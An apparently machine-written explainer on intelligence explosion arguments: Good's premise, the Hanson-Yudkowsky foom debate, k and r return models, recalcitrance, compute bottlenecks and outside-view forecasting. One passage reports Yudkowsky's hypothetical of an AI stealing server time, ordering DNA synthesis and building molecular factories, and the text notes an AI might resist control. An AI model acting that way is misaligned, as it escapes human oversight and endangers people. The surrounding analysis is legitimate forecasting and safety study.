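# Returns on cognitive reinvestment: the central question in intelligence explosion arguments since 2013

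## What is meant by returns on cognitive reinvestment?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, and so on until machines far exceed human ability. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

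If the premises hold, each machine is better than the last, but the premises don't determine how much better. Suppose the second machine gains ten points on some scale over the first, the third adds five, the fourth two and a half, and so on. Every generation designs a better successor, as Good supposed, but the total gain never reaches twenty points. Good did not try to estimate the size of the improvements. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

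Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had been a little more cautious. He imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, and then, for slightly more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They teach this last machine its own construction and ask it for "a far more economical and larger machine". But Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and suggested in a footnote that a brain with too many neurons might run into "insuperable problems of organisation", as overgrown businesses and countries do. This was already an argument about returns, since it implies that enlarging a mind could at some point stop improving it. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, and guessed that the whole development would come in 1978.

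Nearly half a century later, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, wrote a long report on the missing quantity. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) asks whether an AI that uses its thinking to improve its own thinking gains enough to keep improving. Yudkowsky also thinks Good started from a stronger condition than the argument needs. Natural selection produced human minds even though it has no foresight and cannot write a paper on computer science. A machine that was very good at building AIs but poor at, say, charming people might start an intelligence explosion without being ultraintelligent.

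### The debate behind the report

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in a series of blog posts over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson described an imaginary firm, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world, and asked what would persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had tried something close to this in the 1960s. His team demonstrated the mouse and hypertext, then lost most of its funding. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed the point, because people who improve their tools leave the human brain unchanged, whereas an AI could rewrite the mind that does the improving. Near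 the end, he complained that Hanson's models left out minds that grow larger or redesign themselves. Hanson answered that economists routinely model product improvement, and that how easily the parts of a mind improve was "exactly the debate we've been having".

The two of them disagreed about a rate of return, and blog posts had not settled it. In *New report*, the post that released the 2013 report, Yudkowsky called the 40,000-word report the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate. The formal literature was of little help. Anders Sandberg had surveyed mathematical models of technological speed-up in 2010 and found a "notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur".

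Sandberg did find models of faster growth in general. In a 1998 paper, Hanson describes an economy whose workers are emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Computers then turn directly into skilled labour, and output doubles in a matter of months. Growth is fast because workers can be copied. No mind in the model is smarter than the smartest living human, and none designs a smarter one. Writers have used "Singularity" for both this acceleration and Good's idea, but either could happen without the other. An economy of emulations might grow much faster with no gain in the quality of thought, and a single research project might improve its AI enormously before the effect appeared in any national accounts.

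### Four things to buy with thought

Cognitive reinvestment means using the output of thinking to produce more, faster or better thinking. An AI might write and install a better learning algorithm, earn money to rent servers, or design a faster chip. The improved AI then does the next round of work. The return is the additional cognitive ability gained from each round. People also reinvest in schools, instruments and computers, but they cannot hire researchers with brains three times the normal size.

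Yudkowsky distinguishes four ways to invest a given amount of computing power: in more minds, in larger minds, in faster minds, or in better-designed ones. His ranking is informal:

quantity < (size, speed) < quality

Speed ranks above quantity because a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn. Several slow processors can't always do the work of a fast one, because some steps depend on the results of earlier steps. To illustrate the effect of size, Yudkowsky imagines replacing a team of researchers with ten times as many, each with a brain one-fifth as large. He thinks the new team would probably get less done on most intellectual problems, despite having twice as much brain tissue. Design ranks highest because no number of chimpanzees can match the intellectual output of one human, a gap he attributes mostly to how the two brains work and only partly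 to their size.

He admits to "considerable handwaving", and some parts of the ranking are better supported than others. The claim that speed beats quantity can nearly be proved if both take the same resources, though speed has no advantage on a task that splits cleanly into independent pieces. The case for design over everything else rests mainly on one comparison between two species. The ranking also covers only where the next unit of computing power would help most. Better design could be the best of the four investments and still return too little to sustain a run of improvement.

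The ranking explains why Yudkowsky found the emulation economy such a poor guide, since it grows by quantity, the option he puts last. Hanson replied, in a comment that Yudkowsky printed as a footnote, that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean calling it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed but still thought the omission predictably biased the forecast downward.

### Doing without a definition

Yudkowsky's working definition of intelligence, which he had made for other purposes, is "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization here means steering the future toward outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. The chess computer Deep Blue did this when it pushed the board toward positions it labelled as wins while Garry Kasparov pushed the other way. "Cross-domain" distinguishes people from Deep Blue, and also from bees, which build hives, and beavers, which build dams. An engineer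 can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. "Efficient" distinguishes people from natural selection, which also produces good designs of many kinds but needs far more time and computation to find them. Under this definition, an improved mind achieves higher-ranked outcomes in more kinds of problem with less computation.

He gives this definition but does not build on it, because a definition can put a theory into the question. Someone who wants to know why fire is hot can point to the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks. If they begin by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, they have assumed a false theory. The definition is also hard to apply, since historians and biologists have recorded hardly anything that corresponds to the narrowness of a target in a space of possibilities.

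A definition of self-improvement can also seem to settle the question without addressing it. Matt Mahoney defined self-improvement as a rise in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated system, meaning the length of the shortest program that would reproduce it. Under that definition, self-improvement provably goes no faster than the logarithm of time. The proof doesn't rule out a program working on its own code for a week and becoming able to design proteins. Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean whatever in brains lets them play chess, price bonds and work out gravity from observations of the sky.

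This seems like the right way to ask the question, but a rate of return needs a unit. One reader, commenting on the post in which Yudkowsky released the report, could not tell what units its "cognitive work" was measured in, and the report has no general answer. In practice, the evidence is measured in whatever units each field uses, such as ratings for chess programs, cubic centimetres for skulls, and published papers for science. A steep curve in one of these units does not imply a steep curve in another.

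### Fizzle, combustion, explosion

Yudkowsky sketches three possible answers to keep the question from becoming too abstract, each with an argument and a story of what would follow. He sorts them by a number *k*, a term from nuclear engineering for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. He uses it figuratively for how much further improvement each unit of improvement leads to. The process dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one.

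In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below one. The argument for this comes from computer science, where most interesting problems involve a search through exponentially many possibilities. Each equal step in performance therefore multiplies the computing power required, and the easy improvements are found first. An AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gets back something like log(*w*). If it reinvests that, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)). With natural logarithms and *w* at 1,000, the first return is about 6.908, and endless reinvestment raises it only to about 6.915.

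In the accompanying story, engineers build AIs as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but the easy discoveries are gone, a million von Neumanns achieve only logarithmically more than one, and human workers cost less. Faster chips help so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories. Life goes on mostly as before for centuries. The story claims much more than the argument supports, because an AI could be bad at improving itself and still do a great deal of paid work more cheaply than a person. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended this fizzle scenario seriously and at length, but he noted that people who expect nothing to happen have little reason to write a paper about it.

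The "intelligence combustion" scenario puts *k* slightly above one, using the world economy as its model. For many decades people have made discoveries and reinvested the proceeds, and output has grown roughly exponentially, without collapsing or running away. On this view, there is no reason for that pattern to change when machines do some of the thinking. Any one AI would be small compared with an economy of seven billion people (the 2013 figure), so most progress in AI would continue to come from the rest of the world. The first AIs are expensive and do a small share of the thinking. As they get cheaper, their share rises and economic growth speeds up, perhaps until the economy doubles every month to every year, compared with roughly every fifteen years in 2013. The upheaval would be unprecedented, but people would have some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson, but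 notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

Yudkowsky's own answer is the "intelligence explosion", with *k* well above one and a short interval between rounds. His first reason is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which is evidence against the claim that each step up in intelligence takes exponentially more work than the last. His second reason is that all the compound growth in human history, from farming to computers, happened while people could not enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the low-level algorithms their brains run on. An AI could make all three kinds of change. This second reason is weaker than it looks. Having these extra options would not leave an AI worse off, but how much they would help depends on the returns they bring, which is the point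 in dispute.

In this story, the first AI to reach sustainable returns rewrites its software, or buys or steals time on other people's servers, so it can improve without waiting for new chip factories. By the time those gains run out, it can solve protein structure prediction, which was still unsolved in 2013. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster processors. A rise too fast for people to respond to is usually called a "hard takeoff" or "foom". Yudkowsky declines to say how long the early phase might last, mentioning durations from seconds to years.

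He warns that the three stances lie on a single spectrum, which combines several quantities that may vary independently. One is how long each round of improvement takes. If each round required a new generation of chips, even large gains would come years apart. Another is where the gains occur. High returns could go to one project, as in the story about proteins, or to thousands of AI developers trading improvements with one another, and *k* alone does not determine which. Yudkowsky leaned toward the single project, mostly because he expected returns high enough to put one project out of reach of the rest.

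### What the question leaves out

Yudkowsky sets aside the possibility that an AI might not want to improve itself as fast as it can. He argues that most AIs would have a reason to seek greater ability because it helps with nearly any goal, whether that is a flourishing civilization or a universe full of giant cheesecakes. More importantly, one first has to know how fast AIs can improve. If they can only improve slowly, there is little sense in designing one that prefers to.

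Yudkowsky treats regulation the same way. He wants to avoid a circular argument in which an explosion doesn't matter because monitoring would prevent it, and a failure of monitoring doesn't matter because an explosion is impossible. He therefore assumes only the obstacles that already exist, such as the firewalls on people's computers, and no worldwide agency that hunts for self-improving programs. He also asks readers not to treat high returns as good or bad in themselves. In his view, they make it more important to get an AI's goals right, which is a separate subject.

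Yudkowsky considers the arrival date of human-level AI unknowable. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1988 that computers would reach about a hundred teraflops (a hundred trillion operations a second), which he took to be the power of a human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of his forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Yudkowsky's median estimate for the date differed by forty-five years from that of Carl Shulman, a fellow contributor to the 2008 debate. Either of them could study how steeply an AI would improve once it was near human level without first settling which decade that would happen in.

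## When does reinvestment grow without limit, and when does it die out?

On December 2, 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago started the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks on a rackets court. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split more atoms. Yudkowsky uses this pile to introduce his *k*, the number of new neutrons per old one. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass one between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. As the team laid the 57th layer, they inserted cadmium-covered rods to absorb neutrons, then drew one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. After the last pull, of twelve inches, it doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

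By then *k* was 1.0006. At that value the neutron count takes more than 1,100 generations to double, so the speed depends on how long a generation lasts. Most neutrons, called prompt neutrons, fly out of a splitting atom at once. About 0.6 percent come later, as the fragments break down further. Prompt neutrons alone gave the pile a *k* of 0.9946, too low to sustain the reaction, so the count could grow only as the late ones arrived. If prompt neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two piles with the same *k* can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in speed.

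That is why the explosion scenario requires a high "prompt" *k*, with gains that an AI can reinvest right away. The pile is only a simple starting point, since an AI might resist attempts to control it and uranium does not. Fermi could also predict the layer at which the chain reaction would sustain itself because he understood neutrons, and nobody understands thinking that well.

The logarithmic formula behind the fizzle scenario gives a definite *k*. With 1,000 units of work, reinvesting the first return of 6.908 adds only 0.007, and the next round adds about 0.000007. Each gain is roughly a thousandth of the one before, so *k* is about 0.001. (Qiaochu Yuan corrected the formula in a draft of the report.)

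The result depends heavily on the assumption that a unit of performance is worth a unit of work, which the formula makes when it adds the return to the original investment. If instead each doubling of accumulated work raises performance by one step, which is still a logarithmic return, but each step doubles the rate at which the AI works, the process grows exponentially. We therefore can't infer much from a logarithmic return until we know how much each step of performance contributes to further research.

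### Engineers who run on their own chips

The opposite extreme comes from Moore's law, here taken to mean that computing speed doubles every 18 months. Human engineers achieve this while their brains stay the same speed. Suppose instead that the engineers are programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes 18 months. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, then 4.5, and so on. The sum 18 + 9 + 4.5 + ... is 36 months, so infinitely many doublings would happen within that time.

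Yudkowsky also gives this as a differential equation, y′ = e^y, where y′ is the rate at which y changes. If y is the time the engineers have experienced, computer speed is e^y in suitable units. Engineers running at that speed experience e^y units of time for each unit of ordinary clock time, t, which gives the equation. Starting from y = 0, the solution is y = −log(1 − t), so computer speed is 1/(1 − t), a hyperbola that goes to infinity at t = 1. In this version the engineers benefit from each small improvement immediately, so computer speed becomes infinite after about 26 months instead of 36.

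The argument is older than the 2013 report. Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff published a version in 1985 in which the first doubling takes two years and growth reaches infinity after four. Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up need not be exponential. The total time for all the generations of machines is still finite if the *n*th generation is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

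Nobody in this literature seems to expect infinite speed. Yudkowsky takes the model only as a qualitative hint that research should go a good deal faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking. Even that needs qualifying, because Intel kept up the 18-month doubling by spending exponentially more money and researcher-hours on successive generations of chips. With a constant staff, each doubling would have taken longer than the last, and faster thinking would have had to offset that slowdown before it could shorten the doubling time.

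### Proportionality and recalcitrance

The philosopher David Chalmers wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's argument was missing a premise, which he called the "proportionality thesis". In a later wording, the thesis is that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design. The thesis fails if each gain leads to a smaller gain in the next generation.

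Under the thesis, *k* is exactly one. If δ is a number of points, ability rises by δ points each generation. If δ is a percentage, ability grows exponentially across generations. Progress doesn't speed up in either case unless the generations get shorter, and time isn't part of the thesis.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed that the speed of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Hoffman works out what happens once the AI supplies nearly all the effort itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*.

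- If recalcitrance is constant, *I* grows exponentially.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel, and *I* gains the same amount every month.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the speed of improvement is proportional to *I*², and *I* reaches infinity at a finite date.

The Moore's law argument assumes falling recalcitrance. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last, so a fixed team that keeps doubling a system at regular intervals needs less and less effort per unit. Bostrom mentions Moore's law in a footnote as an example of increasing returns. Hoffman doubts the example because more resources seem to have gone into chips as they improved.

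In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that the hypothesis depends on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the case for scepticism. Bostrom's rule can't overcome it alone, because the growth curve it produces depends on a guess about recalcitrance, and different guesses produce anything from very slow growth to a singularity.

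### The economists' version

Economists who study research have a similar rule whose terms they can try to estimate. It comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use it as the starting point for measuring returns. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

A′/A = L^λ · A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of a technology, A′/A is its growth rate, and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, since doubling their number then less than doubles the growth rate. The exponent β (beta) is above zero if ideas get harder to find. If β is one and research labour is fixed, the growth rate halves each time *A* doubles.

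The two exponents combine into a single number, r = λ/β. In the simple case where λ = 1 and the team has a fixed size, multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β shows that A^β rises by the same amount every year. A^β therefore grows in proportion to cumulative research, the total number of researcher-years so far, and A grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of cumulative research then produces 1/β doublings of A, which equals r doublings because λ = 1. More generally, if research labour grows at a steady percentage, the technology eventually grows at r times that percentage.

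So far people do the research, and the technology has no effect on how many of them there are. AI software is different if it can do the research itself. Software that needs half the computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put this into the equation and get, apart from a constant:

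A′/A = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with *A* only if λ is greater than β, which means *r* is greater than one. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 1, each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a month, the results are as follows.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
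|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 4½ years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | about 85 years |

At *r* = 2, an endless series of doublings would fit into 3.4 months, and the first ten take nearly all of that time. At *r* = 0.5, the software gains the same amount each month for ever. Its growth rate falls toward zero, but it has no ceiling, whereas the logarithmic fizzle stops near 6.915. A *k* below one therefore limits the total gain, while an *r* below one only makes each doubling slower than the last. Ord points out that models of this kind can't produce a ceiling through diminishing returns, and regards this as a by-product of the simple formula.

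Progress that fizzles out in this way can still be dramatic at first. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a case where *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The first five doublings, a roughly thirtyfold improvement, take a bit under a year.

### Harder ideas and faster progress

Eth and Davidson also illustrate what *r* measures with a toy model. One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers contain enough new ideas to double the number of AIs the hardware can run. In the version that fizzles, the next doubling needs 6 papers, which take two AIs three months, and the one after that needs 18, which take four AIs four and a half months. In the version that explodes, the second doubling needs only 3 papers, which take two AIs a month and a half, and each later doubling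 needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The whole infinite series of doublings then takes eight months.

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The explosion happens because the workforce doubles each time while the work needed rises by only half. Diminishing returns to AI research therefore don't by themselves rule out an intelligence explosion. Economists have found that many fields need more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress, which implies a positive β but doesn't establish that *r* is below one.

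This is consistent with Bostrom's rule that rising recalcitrance always means growth slower than exponential, because Bostrom counts effort per unit and the economists count it per doubling. In the exploding version, the first three doublings add 1, 2 and 4 AIs and need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers, so the number of papers needed per added AI falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1.125. In the fizzle, that number rises from 2 to 3 to 4.5. People who argue about whether progress is "getting harder" can easily be measuring effort in these two different ways.

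Human history may contain a loop with *r* above one. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives the example of world population. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, so doubling the population more than doubled output on average. Population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Estimates of *r* for software fall on both sides of one, and the estimate for chess programs is 0.8.

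The condition on *r* assumes that research needs only researchers, but AI research also uses computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) adds this computing power to the same equation. If extra researchers are a poor substitute for experiments, a fixed stock of chips caps effective research no matter how many AIs are doing research. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find, in which case people could start one without any AI researchers. In an intermediate case, *r* is multiplied by labour's share of the research, so if that share is one half, *r* has to exceed two.

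The equation also assumes that every improvement takes effect as soon as it is found. Ord replaces the smooth curve with rounds that each take time. If the rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, ability can't reach infinity by any finite date, no matter how much each round adds, because only finitely many rounds fit before that date. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, say by half each time, ability can reach infinity by a finite date even when every round adds the same amount. Chalmers's thesis would then be enough, even with δ as a fixed number of points.

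The wait for late neutrons is a specific case of this. Ord thinks a minimum round length is very likely, since some useful feedback loops take months or, for chip-making equipment, decades. He considers it plausible that growth would first speed up as AI shortens the rounds, then continue as a much faster exponential, and finally level off. That would still be alarming, because even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of AI progress every year.

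### What should the curve measure?

All of these equations need a number for ability, and the answer can depend on which number one picks. Ord gives the example of Elo ratings, in which a fixed difference between two chess players predicts a fixed expected score. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, so their progress looks linear. But an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, if strength means the odds of beating a given opponent. Measured by those odds, the same programs have improved exponentially. It isn't clear that either description is the right one, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* begins by asking exactly which quantity is supposed to grow. (Thorstad settles on general intelligence, which is about the hardest one to put on a scale.)

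Ord's partial reply is that the choice of scale affects whether growth is faster than exponential, but often doesn't affect whether it reaches infinity in a finite time. If a quantity grows without bound, so does its logarithm. In the Moore's law example, the engineers' experienced time is the logarithm of computer speed, and both become infinite at the same moment.

The reply fails for scales with a maximum. If a system's average time between mistakes rises to infinity, its reliability only reaches 100 percent, perhaps on a fairly narrow set of tasks. And since no real process reaches infinity, agreement about the infinite case is of limited help in predicting the next five years.

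A better reply, at least for *r*, is to measure software by its contribution to AI research. Eth and Davidson say that an improvement "doubles" the software if it helps that research as much as running twice as many copies would. The scale matters because the threshold of one applies only when doubling the software doubles the research labour. Suppose one person counts copies and another counts the square of the number of copies. The second figure doubles twice each time the first doubles once, so where the first person finds an *r* of 0.6, the second finds 1.2 and wrongly predicts acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, similarly says that the level of technology "has no natural units" but that researchers can still identify the returns from data.

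It is much harder to say how many copies of an old model are worth one copy of a better one than to count how many more copies of a program fit on a chip, and possibly no number is enough. Tadepalli argues that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible and splits the returns in two, with one *r* for efficiency and another for the range of research tasks AI can do at all. In his model, both have to exceed one. Chan and colleagues say it is frustratingly unclear how a single measure should weigh the two kinds of improvement. They also note that existing estimates for AI rely on training efficiency, which doesn't translate directly into a number of researchers.

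### One number for the whole climb

The other common objection is that no single *k* or *r* is likely to hold from the first self-improving program to the last. Yudkowsky would agree, since he lists processes whose returns ranged from logarithmic to exponential in the thought put into them and concludes that there is no "single grand law". Chan and colleagues add that *r* must eventually fall below one because computation has physical limits. Davidson and colleagues treat any period of acceleration as one part of an S-curve.

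The objection is right, and it rules out taking the infinities literally. It also weakens any forecast from a measured *r*. Ord shows that returns over a limited range don't determine how the process ends, because a shortfall in one stretch can be made up in another. Even returns that stay above the threshold throughout don't determine it. If A′ is proportional to A log A, then doubling *A* always more than doubles the speed of progress, yet *A* never reaches infinity at a finite date.

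But *r* doesn't have to stay above one for ever to produce an explosion worth worrying about. Suppose *r* is 2 for the first ten doublings and then drops to 0.5, with the first doubling again taking a month. The first ten doublings take 3.3 months. The next five take less than two months more, even though each is slower than the last, because progress was so fast when the drop came. By then the software is about 32,000 times as good as at the start. The slowdown becomes severe only in the following five doublings, which take more than four years. If the drop came after two doublings instead of ten, the same *r* of 2 would have made little difference. So how long *r* stays above one matters as much as how high it is, and nobody knows how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

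## Should forecasts extend past trends or model their causes?

Estimates of *k* and *r* have to come from the past, and two people can draw opposite forecasts from the same trend. In 2001, Yudkowsky met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had a chart extending Moore's law far into the future. Its smooth curve showed when a $1,000 computer would match the power of one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked why the pace should stay the same once there were minds with a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that those minds would keep Moore's law going.

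Kurzweil took the trend as the basic fact and expected superintelligence to do whatever it took to stay on schedule. Yudkowsky thought that engineers cause the trend. Chips get harder to improve, engineers learn more and build better tools, and the net result has been a doubling every 18 months. If the engineers thought faster, the doublings should come sooner. Kurzweil suggested that the difficulty might rise exactly as fast as the machines' ability, which would save the forecast but would be quite a coincidence. (He was answering off the cuff, and may have changed his mind since.)

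A defender of the trend line can point out that anyone can count transistors, while nobody has measured "difficulty" or "knowledge". Yudkowsky responds with an extreme case. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks physics allows minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips. But the example doesn't show how long they would need, because building and testing the chips also takes time.

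### The Phillips curve

Economists had a similar argument in the 1970s. They had observed a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve, during years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. The Federal Reserve then gave up that goal to push unemployment lower. Employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. In 1976, Robert Lucas drew the general lesson, now called the Lucas critique, that a pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another. To predict the effect of a new policy, economists should model the preferences, technology and limited resources that lead people to act as they do. Economists call such a model of underlying causes "microfoundations".

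Yudkowsky wants microfoundations for the intelligence explosion. For example, he would model how the ratings of chess programs depend on computing power and on the time engineers spend improving the algorithms, instead of plotting the ratings over time. One could then ask what happens when the engineers change. The model would also have to reproduce recorded trends, which rules out some possibilities.

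He thinks this test already counts against a fizzle in chip design. He argues that if chips got harder to improve so quickly that even AI engineers running on them couldn't speed up progress, human engineers should have achieved less than exponential growth. But Intel's research effort was growing too, and research labour that grows at a steady rate produces exponential progress at any positive *r*, even well below 1. Without knowing how fast the research effort grew, we therefore can't tell from the historical trend whether to expect a fizzle or an explosion.

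### Hanson's case against inside views

Hanson is the main defender of the other approach, which psychologists call the outside view. It ignores the details of a task and looks at how long similar tasks usually take. People who are asked when they will finish their Christmas shopping tend to name a date that is much too early. They do better if they recall when they finished last year. Imagining where and how they will shop makes their estimates more optimistic and less accurate. Similarly, the people who run a project tend to predict its completion less accurately than outsiders who have seen similar projects.

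Hanson thinks most writing about a coming singularity takes the inside view, adding details about how it might happen while errors accumulate. People who hear this criticism usually explain why their case is exceptional, as many did during the dotcom boom.

He also distrusts new concepts. Anyone can invent an abstraction, so he thinks we should test new ones on subjects we already know a lot about. The distant future is "just the wrong place to try new things". In *Vet Abstractions*, he calls this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk. It applies quite well to terms like "optimization power", which Yudkowsky used to forecast an unfamiliar case without first measuring it in a familiar one.

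### A few exponential modes

Hanson bases his own outside view on two million years of world economic output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fits a curve to 54 estimates of that output and finds that it grew at a roughly steady percentage rate for very long periods, separated by a few jumps to a much higher rate.

| Mode of growth | Time for output to double | When it became dominant |
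|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last row looks odd because Hanson's model treats the industrial revolution as a slow transition that was still under way when he wrote, when output was actually doubling about every 15 years. Each mode is more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. If the next jump is like the earlier ones, or like the jump from the growth of animal brains to hunting, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Yudkowsky gives Hanson's forecast as a doubling time of a month to a year. Hanson calls the suggestion fantastic, but says the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic beforehand.

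The precision of Hanson's forecast is misleading, because a simple sum of four exponentials fits the data almost as well as his preferred model, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7. The simple sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Hanson also tested both models by using only data up to 1900 to predict twentieth-century growth. The simple sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold, because it put the transition about forty years too late, though it got the new doubling time nearly right.

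There is also very little data to extrapolate from. The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), considers the data set too small and sees too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. The older output figures also rely on rough population estimates. *A note on historical economic growth*, from the blog Cold Takes, describes a rival reading in which growth accelerated continuously as more people had more ideas. The note calls Hanson's extrapolation reasonable as a best guess, but sees no strong reason for the growth modes to follow any particular pattern. Both readings point to dramatically faster growth this century, so taking an outside view doesn't have to mean forecasting little change.

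### An economy of copied workers

The growth modes don't show what would cause the next jump. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay for IEEE Spectrum, Hanson argues that improving one sector can't be enough to cause it. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was under a tenth of the US economy. But about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything.

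He thinks the most likely machine of this kind is a brain emulation. Engineers would scan a brain in enough detail to locate every part of every neuron, then simulate how each part turns inputs into outputs. They could do this without understanding how the mind works. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy might cost only thousands.

Growth would then speed up for three reasons. Employers could make new workers much faster than people can raise and educate children, which Hanson thinks could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. Workers would get cheaper as fast as computers do. And faster economic growth would increase the use and study of computers, so computers would improve faster too.

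Yudkowsky complains that Hanson leaves out larger, faster and better-designed minds. This is partly unfair, because Hanson's essay does describe emulations that run faster than human brains and speed up decisions, though not better-designed ones. Hanson replies that every model omits important factors, but this doesn't answer the charge that his omissions all push the forecast down, which they probably do. It is harder to say whether the forecast as a whole is too low, because a simple model may also leave out obstacles, and Yudkowsky conceded that his alternative gave only a direction ("way up") and no figure.

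### Which past cases count?

An outside view needs a class of similar cases, and people choose different ones. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose farming and industry. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky describes a commenter who chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. He calls arguing over which class to use "reference class tennis".

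In his view, the experiments support the outside view only where the new case resembles past cases about as closely as those cases resemble each other, as with this year's Christmas shopping and last year's. The first AI that redesigns itself may not be much like the invention of farming, and he takes the number of rival "obvious" reference classes as a sign that it differs too much from past cases. When people disagree about causes, he can at least ask how simple each proposed cause is and whether it fits the evidence, but he doesn't know how to choose between two reference classes.

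*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also argues that we correct for the planning fallacy because experiments have found a bias in a known direction, and that this doesn't show that trends can predict unprecedented events. In the post's discussion, Hanson replied that his critic would "offer no other basis for estimating such rates". It is reasonable to ask for one, because someone who says that growth will be faster than the trend, but can't say how much faster, gives a planner little to work with.

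One of Hanson's outside-view forecasts has since failed. At a conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked researchers with twenty years in their field how far AI had come toward human level in that time. They said about 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration, so he concluded that at least a century of work probably remained. According to the blog post *IABIED* (2025), Hanson may well have been right about the research he asked about, but people working on neural networks, who mostly met at a different conference, were already seeing progress speed up. The field later moved to neural networks, whose pace Hanson had not measured.

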